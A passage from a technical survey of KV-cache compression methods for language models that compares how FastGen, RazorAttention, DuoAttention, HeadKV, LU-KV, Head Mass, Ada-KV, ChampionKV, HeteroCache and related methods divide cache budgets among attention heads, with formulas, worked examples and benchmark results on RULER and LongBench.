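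On RULER, with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 95.28 with ADIndex and 95.37 without it, and GLM-5.1 averaged 95.35 with it and 95.45 without. The gap was slightly larger at 128,000 tokens, where DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 93.34 with ADIndex and 93.69 without. The whole system ran 1.54 times as fast as ordinary DSA at 128,000 tokens, but it ran slower at 16,000 because some banks were nearly as large as the text.

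Layers can share a selection too. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers of a DSA model share 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. They removed three quarters of the indexers from a model with 30 billion parameters and let the layers without one reuse the nearest earlier selection. Quality hardly changed, and the time to read a prompt of 200,000 tokens fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds. In one version, they trained each remaining indexer to serve several layers and proved that this is equivalent to training it on the average of those layers' attention, so its target is an average over both heads and layers.

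Qi and colleagues' tests suggest that reuse across layers lowers scores on very long texts. With their implementation of IndexCache, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 90.13 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, 3.56 points below ordinary DSA. MISA, which runs only some of the indexer's heads for each query, scored 84.93. On LongBench, both methods stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary DSA.

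## Fixed cache budgets for each head

A method that gives every KV head its own list of tokens must also set the length of each list. One option is to test the model once before deployment, store a budget for every KV head and use the same budgets for every prompt. Applying the stored budgets adds almost no overhead. They are also available before the prompt arrives, so the software can trim the short caches while the model is still reading, whereas PeekKV has to hold the full cache until the answer begins. However, fixed budgets can't be adjusted for a prompt that depends on unusual heads.

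### FastGen, a precursor

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tells You What to Discard*, introduced FastGen, which tests the heads anew on each prompt but already gives different heads different kinds of cache. After prefill, it considers five rules for every head, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Keep only special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text.
2. Keep punctuation as well.
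3. Add the tokens with the highest accumulated attention, as in H2O.
4. Add the most recent tokens.
5. Keep everything.

Each head gets the rule that uses the least memory while preserving a chosen share of its attention. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on special tokens, 0.10 on punctuation, 0.06 on other heavily attended tokens, 0.03 on other recent tokens and 0.01 elsewhere. If the required share is 0.95, keeping the first three groups is enough, because they total 0.96. If it is 0.98, the head must also keep the other recent tokens, which bring the total to 0.99.

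In Llama-65B, most heads in the middle layers needed only special tokens, while more heads in the first and last layers needed the full cache. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers written with and without compression, so compression that did no harm should win about half the time. The compressed 65-billion-parameter model won 49.8% of comparisons with 36.0% of its cache removed and 40.9% with 56.3% removed. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse, winning 30.8% with 56.6% removed.

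FastGen relies on each head behaving during the answer as it did on the prompt. The researchers found this roughly true over the first 30 steps of answers to mathematics problems. But a retrieval head that attends mainly to the first token throughout a prompt could look like a head that needs only special tokens. FastGen's test, like H2O's score, requires the full attention matrix. In Xiao and colleagues' tests of DuoAttention, FastGen ran out of memory beyond 24,000 tokens on Llama-2-7B and 32,000 on Llama-3-8B.

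### RazorAttention and repeated random tokens

*RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests the heads only once, without real text. It repeats a sequence of 2,500 random tokens four times and runs the model on the result. The tokens have no meaning that could attract attention, so any attention to earlier copies reflects the head's own matching behaviour.

The test scores each head in two ways. The induction score is the head's attention to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, which is where an induction head would attend. The echo score is the head's attention to that previous occurrence. The top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score keep their full cache. Every other head keeps the first four tokens and either the most recent 4,000 tokens or the most recent fifth of the text, whichever is larger.

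For long texts, the method keeps 15% + 85% × 1/5 = 32% of the cache, compressing it about threefold. It saves less on shorter texts. With 8,000 tokens, the window covers half the text, so the method keeps 57.5% of the cache.

To check that the choice of heads matters, Tang and colleagues varied which heads kept the full cache and gave the others only the latest 4,000 tokens. The scores are for English questions about single documents.

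| Heads with a full cache | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.94 |
| Retrieval heads | 45.48 |
| Random heads | 40.70 |
| None | 40.81 |

Protecting the retrieval heads recovers about three quarters of what the model loses when every head has a short cache, while protecting random heads recovers none of it. This result comes from one dataset, but results on the needle test are similar. Qwen1.5-7B scored 69.54 with the top 5% of induction heads protected and 86.59 with the top 14%, compared with 87.05 for the full cache. The top 1% of echo heads also had a full cache in both runs. In Llama-2-7B-80K, adding that 1% of echo heads clearly improved retrieval.

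RazorAttention also replaces the entries each head drops with a single "compensation token". Its key k̂ and value v̂ are the averages of the dropped keys and values, and it counts as many times as there were dropped entries, *N*. Leaving out the scaling by √*d*, the head's output becomes

$$o=\frac{N e^{q\cdot\hat k}\,\hat v+\sum_{j\in\text{kept}}e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{N e^{q\cdot\hat k}+\sum_{j\in\text{kept}}e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

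If all the dropped keys were identical, the compensation token would reproduce the original output exactly. It works much less well for an isolated fact. Suppose a head drops 1,000 entries, and the current query has a dot product of 8 with one of them and 0 with the rest. That entry would have had a weight of *e*⁸ ≈ 2,981 before normalisation, about three times as much as all the others together. The compensation token has a total weight of only about 1,008, and the important entry contributes just a thousandth of the token's averaged value. The token therefore preserves the general background of the dropped text, but the model has to rely on the protected heads for single facts.

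With the compensation token, Qwen1.5-7B averaged 35.87 on LongBench, compared with 36.03 for the full cache and 34.16 for H2O. Llama-3-8B's average fell from 35.44 to 34.86. Llama-3-8B uses GQA, with four query heads sharing each KV head, and Tang and colleagues keep a full cache for the whole group if any of the four qualifies. If 15% of the query heads qualify and are scattered at random, about 48% of the KV heads need a full cache (1 − 0.85⁴).

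Models that use ALiBi, a way of encoding position, need no test. Each head subtracts from its dot products a penalty that grows with distance, at a rate that differs between heads. Tang and colleagues use the weights to estimate the distance at which each head's attention becomes negligible, and limit its cache to that distance. Baichuan2-13B, which uses ALiBi, averaged 36.41 on LongBench before compression and 36.45 after.

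### DuoAttention and learned gates

A head's attention pattern is indirect evidence of what the model would lose if the head had a short cache. DuoAttention, by Xiao and colleagues, measures that loss directly. It gives each KV head a gate α, like those in RLKV, that mixes the head's output under full attention with its output when it attends to only the first 128 and the latest 256 tokens.

All gates start at 1, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The training texts are extracts from books with ten random passkeys of 32 words each hidden in them, which the model must repeat at the end. Ordinary text would be a poor choice because most of its words are predictable from nearby words, so closing an important gate would rarely cause an error. The loss compares the model's final hidden vectors with the gates, *H*ᵐⁱˣᵉᵈ, to those of the original model, *H*ᶠᵘˡˡ, at the positions where the model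 repeats the passkeys:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t\in\text{passkeys}}\big\lVert H^{\text{full}}_{i,t}-H^{\text{mixed}}_{i,t}\big\rVert^2+0.05\sum_h|\alpha_h|$$

Here *i* runs over the *n* training texts. The second term pushes every gate towards zero, so a gate stays open only if closing it would change the output enough to outweigh this penalty. Training takes 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs. The heads with the highest gate values then keep their full cache, and the rest become streaming heads.

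Xiao and colleagues measure output instead of attention because attention scores leave out the value vectors, are hard to compare between heads and layers, and don't show how a change in one head affects the rest of the model. In Mistral-7B, passkey retrieval was much better with gates than with attention profiles computed on the same training texts.

Because each head's type is fixed, the software can reorder the heads in advance and store each layer's cache as two rectangular blocks, one long and one short. It can also trim the streaming heads' caches after each chunk of the prompt, which lowers peak memory during prefill.

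With a full cache in 25% of its heads, Llama-2-7B matched the original model on needle tests. A long-context version of Llama-3-8B, which uses GQA, did so with 50%. These settings may not be the minimums, and the models differ in other ways, but sharing KV heads is a likely reason for the difference. One gate controls a group of four query heads, so the whole group needs a full cache if even one of them does. If a quarter of the query heads needed distant tokens and were scattered at random, 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% of the KV heads would serve at least one of them. If those query heads were concentrated in as few groups as possible, 25% would be enough. The 50% setting lies between these two cases.

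Half of Llama-3-8B's 256 KV heads is 128, while a quarter of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 is 256, so the higher percentage doesn't mean a larger cache. But 128 is still far more than the roughly 30 KV heads that serve Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads by Bayram's count. Many KV heads may therefore hold useful distant entries even though none of their query heads passes a test for retrieval.

Llama-3-8B passed needle tests at up to 1,048,000 tokens with a full-length cache for half its KV heads. With the same share of full-length heads, Llama-3-70B solved 47.09% of a set of short programming problems, compared with 47.85% for the full cache, 36.09% for TOVA and 32.12% for H2O. On a single processor, total memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama-2-7B and up to 1.67 for Llama-3-8B.

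The all-or-nothing division limits how much the method can compress the cache. If half the heads must keep everything, the cache can never shrink by more than half. The gates are also trained on a copying task, and the RLKV experiments showed that gates trained on mathematics problems protect written reasoning better.

### HeadKV and graded budgets

*Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two kinds of cache with a continuous range of sizes. Its method, HeadKV, modifies both the copy score of Wu and colleagues and the test used to compute it.

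The new test requires an inference before the retrieval. The hidden text gives the ages of John and Mary and the favourite activity of each, and the question asks for the favourite activity of the younger one. The wrong person's activity acts as a distractor. Like CompressKV's score, the new one credits a head for attention to any part of the right answer *c*:

$$S_h=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a^{(h)}_{t,i}\,\mathbf 1\big[\text{token}_{t,i}\in c\big]$$

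*N* is the length of the answer, and *a* is the head's *i*-th largest attention mass at step *t*. Suppose the answer has ten tokens, and at one step a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the sink and 0.20 and 0.10 on two answer tokens. Both answer tokens are among its ten most-attended tokens, so the head scores 0.03 for that step. It would get zero under the copy score, which is zero for most heads and so can't be used to rank them.

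To turn scores into budgets, HeadKV takes a fraction 1/β of every head's equal share *b* and puts it into a common pool. With *n* heads in the model and scores scaled to sum to one, the budget of head *h* is

$$b_h=\Big(b-\frac b\beta\Big)+S_h\cdot\frac{b}{\beta}\,n$$

In a model with 1,000 heads, an average budget of 128 entries and β = 2, every head gets at least 64 entries. A head with 1% of the total score gets another 640. Each head then fills its budget using SnapKV's scores and also keeps the last eight prompt tokens.

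Fu and colleagues tested the method on six LongBench question-answering datasets. The inputs averaged 8,683 tokens, so 128 cache entries are about 1.5% of that length.

| Budgets, average of 128 entries per head | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (SnapKV) | 26.43 | 26.65 |
| Ada-KV | 28.52 | 28.09 |
| HeadKV with the copy score | 30.38 | 31.01 |
| HeadKV with the new score, ordinary needles | 31.04 | 31.02 |
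| HeadKV with the new score, reasoning needles | 32.00 | 31.41 |
| Full cache | 32.90 | 32.98 |

Most of the gain comes from giving retrieval heads more cache space, which allocating by the copy score already does. The reasoning test and new score together add 1.62 points in Llama-3-8B but only 0.40 in Mistral-7B. The comparison also favours HeadKV somewhat, because its reported result is the best from eight values of β.

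When the average budget rises to 1,024 entries per head, the differences almost disappear. Llama-3-8B scores 31.65 with equal budgets and 32.95 with HeadKV. At this size, even a head given too small a share of the budget keeps most of the entries that affect its output.

### LU-KV and the value of one more entry

A head with a high score won't necessarily gain much from a larger cache. If the method that ranks the head's tokens is bad at predicting which ones it will need, the extra places go to the wrong tokens. *Predicting Future Utility* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, LU-KV, on this observation.

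They define the true importance of an entry by looking ahead. The model writes its answer with a full cache, and the entry's importance is the largest contribution it makes at any step *t* of that answer:

$$I_{h,j}=\max_{t}\ \alpha^{(h)}_{t,j}\,\big\lVert W_O^{(h)}v^{(h)}_j\big\rVert$$

Taking the maximum means that an entry the head reads strongly only once still counts in full. For each head and each possible budget, LU-KV then calculates the total importance of the entries that the chosen token score would evict. It looks for the set of budgets that minimizes the sum of these losses.

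Giving each new place to the head that would gain most from it can produce a poor allocation when the token score ranks entries in the wrong order. Suppose the next three entries on head A's list have importance 5, 1 and 4, and those on head B's list have 3, 2 and 1. With four places to fill, this rule picks 5, 3, 2 and then a 1 from either list, for a total of 11. It misses the 4 because that entry comes after the 1 on head A's list. LU-KV first smooths each list so that the gains never increase, which turns 5, 1, 4 into 5, 2.5, 2.5. The same rule then gives head A three places and head B one, for a total of 13. In the researchers' tests, this procedure matched an exact but much slower search.

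The true importance is unknown when a user sends a prompt, so Tang and colleagues calculate the budgets in advance. They take a passage of about 4,000 tokens from an AI-written Chinese novel and 30 questions about it. They find the best budgets for each question and average them, then repeat this for many levels of compression and store a table for each token score. The tables come from a single passage, but the best budgets followed similar patterns on other tasks, including question answering and retrieval.

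The table shows RULER scores at 16,000 tokens with 80% of the cache removed before the question arrives. KeyDiff scores tokens based on the geometry of their keys.

| Model and token score | Full cache | Equal budgets | Ada-KV | LU-KV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SnapKV | 86.6 | 29.5 | 37.5 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B, KeyDiff | 86.6 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SnapKV | 95.0 | 43.9 | 44.0 | 80.5 |
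| Qwen2.5-32B, KeyDiff | 95.0 | 75.0 | 80.8 | 88.9 |

In both models, budgets matter most with the weaker token score. SnapKV's score does badly here, where it is computed without the question, but better budgets recover most of the loss. Tang and colleagues call the remaining degradation minimal. That fits LongBench, where Mistral-7B scores 45.79 with SnapKV's token score and 47.30 with the full cache, but not RULER, where the same setting still loses almost 17 points.

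The gains are also uneven, and average budgets can hurt a task where equal budgets worked well. With SnapKV's token score, LU-KV lowered Mistral-7B's average on LongBench's code tasks from 60.98 to 57.69, although it raised Qwen2.5-32B's average. With KeyDiff, it lowered Mistral-7B's score on the simplest needle task from 94.6 to 85.6.

### Head Mass and repeating the text

Because a model's division of attention among its heads is stable, Maiorca and colleagues set each head's budget without using any questions. In their method, Head Mass, the model reads a document and then repeats it, a procedure they take from an earlier method, KVzip. Repeating the document requires every part of it at some point, so the repetition stands in for all the questions a user might ask.

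The calculation has four steps:

1. For each entry of the document, find the largest attention it receives from any query in the repetition, weighted by the size of what the head would pass on, and divided by the size of the input vector at that query.
2. Rank the entries of all KV heads together and keep the fraction that the cache has room for, such as one eighth.
3. Record what share of each head's entries survives.
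4. Average these shares over 200 documents from pretraining data.

In symbols, if *m* is the surviving share of KV head *h* in document *X*, *B* the fraction of the whole cache to keep and *H* the number of KV heads, the budget is

$$\beta_h=H\,B\;\mathbb E_X\!\left[\frac{m_h(X)}{\sum_{g}m_g(X)}\right]$$

The surviving shares always add up to *HB*, so the formula reduces to the average surviving share. The method also guarantees each head at least about 1% of its entries. Suppose a model has four KV heads, and at eightfold compression an average of 35%, 10%, 4% and 1% of their entries survive. For a 4,096-token text, the heads would keep about 1,434, 410, 164 and 41 entries, compared with 512 each if the budgets were equal.

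Head Mass sets only the budgets. Maiorca and colleagues choose the tokens with Expected Attention, a score that estimates how much attention an entry will receive from future queries and needs no training. The table gives RULER scores at 4,096 tokens with an eighth of the cache kept. The first three rows all use Expected Attention to score tokens. KVzip instead repeats each new document at run time and computes both budgets and token scores from the repetition.

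| Budgets | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-KV | 72.8 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 34.0 |
| LU-KV | 75.2 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 85.1 |
| Head Mass | 91.8 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 84.3 |
| KVzip | 92.3 | 92.8 | 89.6 | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| Full cache | 95.4 | 95.7 | 91.0 | 95.7 | 92.2 |

A stored table thus performs nearly as well as a method that runs the model over every document twice. It also far outperforms Ada-KV, which adapts to each document but here can only move entries between heads of the same layer. Part of Head Mass's advantage may therefore come from moving entries between layers.

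LU-KV and Head Mass perform about equally well on three of the five models, but LU-KV falls far behind on the two Qwen3 models. The reason is unclear. Tang and colleagues did not test LU-KV on these models, and Maiorca and colleagues did the calibration themselves where no published table existed. The two methods rank the heads similarly in all five models, with correlations of 0.80 or 0.81, so the correlation doesn't predict where LU-KV falls behind. But on LongBench at the same compression, Qwen3-8B scores about the same with both methods, 46.3 with LU-KV and 46.2 with Head Mass.

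Computing the table for Mistral-7B took 34 minutes. Most of the 200 documents may be unnecessary, since budgets computed from five documents had a median rank correlation of at least 0.995 with budgets computed from the other 195.

### Stable budgets that are wrong

Maiorca and colleagues also tried measuring heads with the queries from the first reading of the text, instead of having the model repeat it. They gave each head a budget proportional to the total score of its entries. The same rule worked well with queries from the repetition, so the choice of queries explains the difference in performance. These results are for Qwen3-8B on RULER at 4,096 tokens.

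| Budgets, with Expected Attention as the token score | Fourfold | Eightfold | Sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, queries from the first reading | 61.1 | 53.0 | 37.7 |
| Proportional, queries from the repetition | 94.8 | 91.9 | 73.1 |
| Head Mass | 95.0 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| Ada-KV | 88.4 | 72.8 | 46.5 |

Budgets from the first reading did worse than Ada-KV at every level of compression. Their correlation with Head Mass was slightly negative, so they were almost useless for identifying which heads needed cache space.

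Maiorca and colleagues also applied the full Head Mass procedure, with its common ranking of all entries, to queries from the first reading. In Qwen3-8B, the budgets from one document had a median correlation of 0.96 with those from the other 199, nearly as high as the 0.98 for queries from the repetition, so instability across documents was not the problem. However, the correlation between the first-reading budgets and the real Head Mass budgets was only 0.13.

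A simple example suggests how this can happen. Suppose one head always puts 0.90 of its attention on the previous token. During the first reading of a 1,000-token document, almost every entry gets 0.90 from the query right after it, so the scores total about 900. All the entries appear important, but the head will never attend to most of them again. A retrieval head might attend mostly to the first token while reading and give other entries at most 0.05, for a total of about 50. During the repetition, the first head attends to the new copy of the text, so the original entries score almost nothing. The retrieval head now attends to each word in the original, and if it gives each one 0.60, its total is 600.

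Both heads behave the same way on every document, so the measurement from the first reading is stable. But it describes what the heads do while reading, and eviction depends on what the heads will need afterwards. FastGen's test has a similar weakness because it also measures heads while they process the prompt.

### Budgets compared with token scores

Maiorca and colleagues also combined Ada-KV and Head Mass with a better token scorer, KVzap, a small network trained to predict KVzip's scores. Their results on Qwen3-8B separate the benefit of good budgets from the benefit of good token choices.

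| Budgets | Token score | Fourfold | Eightfold | Sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-KV | Expected Attention | 88.4 | 72.8 | 46.5 |
| Ada-KV | KVzap | 94.0 | 89.2 | 49.9 |
| Head Mass | Expected Attention | 95.0 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| Head Mass | KVzap | 94.9 | 92.0 | 73.0 |

At eightfold compression, the better token score adds 16.4 points with Ada-KV's budgets but only 0.2 with Head Mass. Head Mass probably gives the most important heads enough room to keep the right tokens even when the ranking is imperfect. At sixteenfold compression, good budgets add over 20 points with either token score.

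A fixed budget for each head protects a token that only one head will read if that head has a large budget, but offers little protection if calibration found that head unimportant. The heads' budgets in Head Mass are based on copying, as are DuoAttention's gates, although the LongBench results suggest that the budgets also work for ordinary questions and summaries. The RULER tests went no further than 8,192 tokens. At that length, Qwen3-8B scored 89.0 with eightfold compression and 93.9 with the full cache.

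It is harder to determine how much a fixed table loses by ignoring the current document. On documents outside the calibration set, the Head Mass budgets correlated at 0.91 to 0.93 with the shares that a refined version of KVzip kept in each head, averaged over 12 documents. At sixteenfold compression on RULER, KVzip scored 91.8 with Qwen3-32B, compared with 79.1 for Head Mass and Expected Attention. With Qwen3-8B, KVzip scored lower, at 59.4 compared with 73.3. KVzip also uses a different token score, so neither gap isolates the effect of adapting the budgets to the document.

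## Cache budgets set from the current input

A method can also measure the heads on each new prompt and divide the cache among them accordingly. PeekKV measures them using the first content token of the answer, but most such methods use attention from the end of the prompt. The best known is Ada-KV, whose rule follows from a bound on the error that eviction can cause. The rule tends to give small budgets to sharply focused heads, whereas fixed tables built from retrieval tests can give the same heads very large ones.

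### Ada-KV's bound and rule

Suppose a head keeps a share *F* of its attention mass after eviction. The evicted entries lose a total of 1 − *F*, and the softmax adds the same amount to the kept entries, so the head's weights change by 2(1 − *F*) in all. Each unit of change can alter the layer's output by at most *C*, the size of the largest value vector in the layer after multiplication by the output matrix. Feng and colleagues add this up over the *H* heads of a layer:

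$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_1\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}2C\,(1-F_h)\ =\ 2C\Big(H-\sum_{h=1}^{H}F_h\Big)$$

Here *y* and *ŷ* are the layer's outputs before and after eviction, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the components. Eviction does not affect *H* or *C*, so the only way to lower the bound is to keep more attention mass in total. Ada-KV therefore divides a layer's *B* places in three steps:

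1. It pools the attention weights of all the heads in the layer.
2. It takes the *B* largest weights.
3. It counts how many of these belong to each head, and that number becomes the head's budget.

No other division can keep more mass, because no *B* weights can add up to more than the *B* largest.

Suppose two heads share four places. One has attention weights of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the other has four weights of 0.25. An equal split gives each head two places and keeps a total attention weight of 0.95 + 0.50 = 1.45. The four largest weights are the 0.90 and three of the 0.25s, so Ada-KV gives the focused head one place and the diffuse head three. This keeps 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65, and the bound falls from 1.10*C* to 0.70*C*.

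Real heads also differ in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, most heads put nearly all their attention on about 5% of the entries, but a few spread it over a much larger share.

In practice, Ada-KV pools SnapKV's scores and then mixes the result with an equal split to protect heads from very small budgets. With *b*\* for a head's pooled budget, the published formula is

$$b_h=0.2\,b^*_h+0.8\,\frac BH$$

Read literally, this gives every head at least 80% of an equal share, and the two heads in the example would get 1.8 and 2.2 places.

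Feng and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so they also measured the actual change in the layer's output on questions about research papers. Adaptive budgets made this change smaller for most samples.

### Results with and without the question

The table shows LongBench averages for Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 49.20 with its full cache. Ada-KV here uses SnapKV's token scores, so the two methods differ only in their budgets.

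| Average budget per head | Equal budgets, question in view | Ada-KV, question in view | Equal budgets, question unseen | Ada-KV, question unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.03 | 42.81 | 26.26 | 27.06 |
| 256 | 44.48 | 45.44 | 28.18 | 29.41 |
| 512 | 46.76 | 47.15 | 31.20 | 32.82 |
| 1,024 | 47.84 | 48.16 | 37.56 | 37.99 |
| 2,048 | 49.09 | 49.15 | 42.86 | 43.55 |

Ada-KV helps in every row, but never by more than 1.62 points. Seeing the question is worth between 6 and 16 points.

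The gains are larger on RULER when the question is unavailable during compression. At 16,000 tokens, Ada-KV raised the average score from 87.59 to 92.67 with 80% of the cache kept, and from 44.02 to 53.29 with 20% kept. With 80% kept, the score rose from SnapKV's 62.4 to 97.6 on one single-needle test and from 85.2 to 99.6 on a test with several similar needles.

Results were less consistent on LongBench's passage-retrieval task, in which the model must identify which of 30 passages matches a summary. When the cache was compressed without the summary, to 2,048 entries per head, Ada-KV lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 88.5 to 85.0 but raised Mistral-7B's from 61.8 to 68.7.

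### ChampionKV and the height of the peak

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ChampionKV*, replace the pooling with one number per head, the largest average attention that any earlier token receives from the last prompt tokens. This peak is a cheap substitute for the standard deviation of the head's attention, with which it correlates at 0.9993 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each head first gets a fifth of an equal share. The method divides the remaining *R* places of the layer in inverse proportion to the peaks *a*:

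$$b_h=b_{\text{floor}}+R\cdot\frac{1/a_h}{\sum_g 1/a_g}$$

With an average budget of 1,000, the two heads from the example each start with 200 places and share the other 1,600. Their peaks are 0.90 and 0.25, so the focused head gets about 548 places in total and the diffuse head about 1,452.

The rule makes an exception for heads whose peak is below 0.01, which get only the minimum budget. Without this exception, a head with a peak of 0.001 would get 250 times the weight of one with a peak of 0.25. As a result, the most diffuse heads get the smallest budgets. They make up about 1% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

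| Model, test and cache kept | SnapKV | ChampionKV | Ada-KV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, LongBench, 64 entries | 40.06 | 41.78 | 42.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LongBench, 512 entries | 47.18 | 47.61 | 47.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 64 entries | 35.49 | 35.23 | 36.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongBench, 512 entries | 41.57 | 41.31 | 41.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RULER, 20% | 94.68 | 96.01 | 94.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RULER, 20% | 87.59 | 88.15 | 82.88 |

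On LongBench, ChampionKV beats equal budgets in 69% of the comparisons by task and budget with the 70-billion-parameter model, but in fewer than half with the two smaller models. Ada-KV does better on LongBench when the cache is very small, and it leads at all four budgets in Mistral-7B.

On RULER with Llama-3.1-8B, however, Ada-KV scores almost five points below equal budgets. Feng and colleagues had found an improvement with the same model and the same share of the cache retained, whether or not the question was available during compression. The two teams used different sets of RULER tasks, but this alone seems unlikely to explain the reversal.

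The two groups also report different speeds for Ada-KV. Feng and colleagues stored the heads' caches end to end, wrote special code to update them, and found that Ada-KV decoded about as fast as SnapKV. Chen and colleagues measured 45 milliseconds per token for Ada-KV and 29 for SnapKV after a prompt of 32,100 tokens. ChampionKV also took 45 milliseconds, so its simpler rule does not avoid the slowdown from unequal caches.

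### When a focused head can manage with few entries

Chen and colleagues observe that a concentrated head typically attends to the first token of the text (the sink) or to evidence for the task. Both types have a high peak, so ChampionKV gives them small budgets. A small budget is safe for a head that attends only to the sink, as long as its attention stays there. It is safe for a head that attends to evidence if the question is already in view and the answer needs only that evidence. PeekKV leaves the sink out when it measures the peak and gives the highest peaks the largest budgets, so a sink-dominated head still gets a small budget but an evidence head gets a large one.

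A small budget is risky when the head's attention will later shift to other tokens. Suppose a retrieval head reads a 10,000-token document before any question arrives. With nothing to look up yet, it puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink, so the method keeps only 100 entries for it. A later question then asks for a detail that would have received 0.60 of the head's attention. If nothing during the reading marked this detail as important, there is about a 1% chance that its entry was kept.

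A diffuse head can lose far more attention mass with less harm. Suppose it spreads its attention evenly over the same 10,000 entries and keeps a random 1,000. It loses 0.90 of its mass, so Ada-KV's bound allows its contribution to the output to change by as much as 1.8*C*. But the head's output is an average of values, and an average of 1,000 values is usually close to the average of all 10,000. The typical error is only 0.03 of the values' standard deviation:

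$$\sqrt{\frac1{1{,}000}-\frac1{10{,}000}}=0.03$$

The bound is so loose here because it has to hold even when the evicted values differ from the kept ones as much as possible. That is realistic for an isolated fact but not for the general background of a text, so ranking by attention mass tends to overestimate how much a diffuse head loses.

How much the two kinds of rule conflict also depends heavily on which queries are used to measure attention. A retrieval head reads few entries for any one question, but it may read almost any entry across all the questions a user could ask. Suppose two heads share 100 cache places for a document with 100 entries, and the cache keeps the sink separately. For each of 100 possible questions, the first head puts 0.60 of its attention on a different entry and the rest on the sink. The second head puts 0.01 on every entry, whatever the question.

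| Queries that set the budgets | Places for the focused head | Places for the diffuse head |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 1 | 99 |
| All 100 questions, taking each entry's largest weight | 100 | 0 |

Both rows use the same pooling rule. The first division is suitable if the model will answer only that question, and the second if it may be asked any of the 100 questions. The second row resembles Head Mass, whose scores come from queries that go through the whole document.

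Ada-KV's needle results show that attention from the end of a document can be a useful guide even when the question is unseen. This may be because some retrieval heads spread their attention over many candidate facts during reading, which would give them a large budget.

### HeteroCache and heads whose attention drifts

*HeteroCache* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a head's focus moves instead of how narrow it is. It compares the 1,000 tokens that a head attends to most at the end of the prompt with its top 1,000 at each of the next 100 steps. The median overlap is the head's stability. Among the heads with compressed caches, budgets are inversely proportional to stability, so a head with a stability of 0.4 gets twice as many places as one with 0.8.

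A head that puts 0.90 of its attention on a single token at every step can still have low stability if that token changes each time. HeteroCache would then give the head a large budget, while ChampionKV would give it a small one if the last prompt tokens attended to the same positions. Stability therefore distinguishes focused heads that stay on the same token from those that switch tokens, whereas peak attention is high for both.

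HeteroCache fixes these budgets in advance, from 50 Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens. It adapts to the current input by changing the contents of some caches while the model writes. For this purpose, Shi and colleagues also measure how similar each head's top tokens are to those of other heads in the layer, and divide the heads into four groups:

| Group | Attention compared with other heads in the layer | Cache on the graphics processor |
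|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Distinctive and stable | Compressed |
| Volatile | Distinctive and unstable | Full |
| Pivot | Representative of a cluster of similar heads | Full |
| Satellite | Similar to its cluster's pivot | Compressed, with a full copy in main memory |

When a pivot's attention has drifted far enough, the system copies the entries for the tokens it now attends to most into the satellites' caches. Using one head's attention to select tokens for several others is safer than sharing one list across the whole layer, because the heads in a cluster attend to similar tokens and the satellites' other entries remain in main memory.

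With half the cache on the graphics processor, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.42 on LongBench, compared with 49.77 for the full cache. On one set of questions about research papers, it scored 46.00 with the complete method, 44.97 with equal budgets for the compressed heads, and 45.32 without fetching entries from main memory. The stability-based budgets therefore seem to matter at least as much as the fetching, though this comparison uses only one dataset.

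### Learned scores and equal retained mass

Ada-KV can pool attention weights because they mean the same thing in every head: each head's weights are shares of a total of one. Gu and colleagues show that their learned retention scores lack this property. During training, the scores *s* of a head's evictable entries become gates on its attention:

$$g_j=\beta\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}$$

The gates always add up to the constant β. Adding the same number *c* to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each gate by *e*ᶜ, which cancels out. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 therefore produce the same gates as scores of 13, 11 and 10. Because training doesn't favor either set, the overall level of a head's scores is arbitrary. If one head had the first set and another had the second, pooling the scores would place all three of the second head's entries above the first head's, even though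 both heads rank their own entries identically.

Gu and colleagues therefore use the learned scores only to rank entries within a head, and set the budgets from attention:

1. They take the attention of the last prompt token, averaged over the query heads that share a KV head.
2. For each KV head, they start with the mass on the sinks and the most recent tokens, which the cache always keeps. They then add the other entries in order of their learned scores.
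3. Each head keeps the smallest number of entries that reaches a target share of its mass. The target is the same for all heads in the layer.
4. They raise or lower the target until the budgets add up to the layer's total.

In the example with four places, a target of 0.75 gives the focused head one place and the diffuse head three, the same result as Ada-KV. The two rules can also give opposite results. Suppose one head has weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and another has ten weights of 0.10. Ignoring the sinks and recent tokens, Ada-KV gives the first head three of the four places and keeps a total mass of 1.10. Equal retained mass, with a target of 0.30, gives the first head one place and the second three, and keeps 0.80. Equal retained mass therefore favours diffuse heads more consistently than Ada-KV, which pools the weights from all heads, because a very diffuse head has no large weights.

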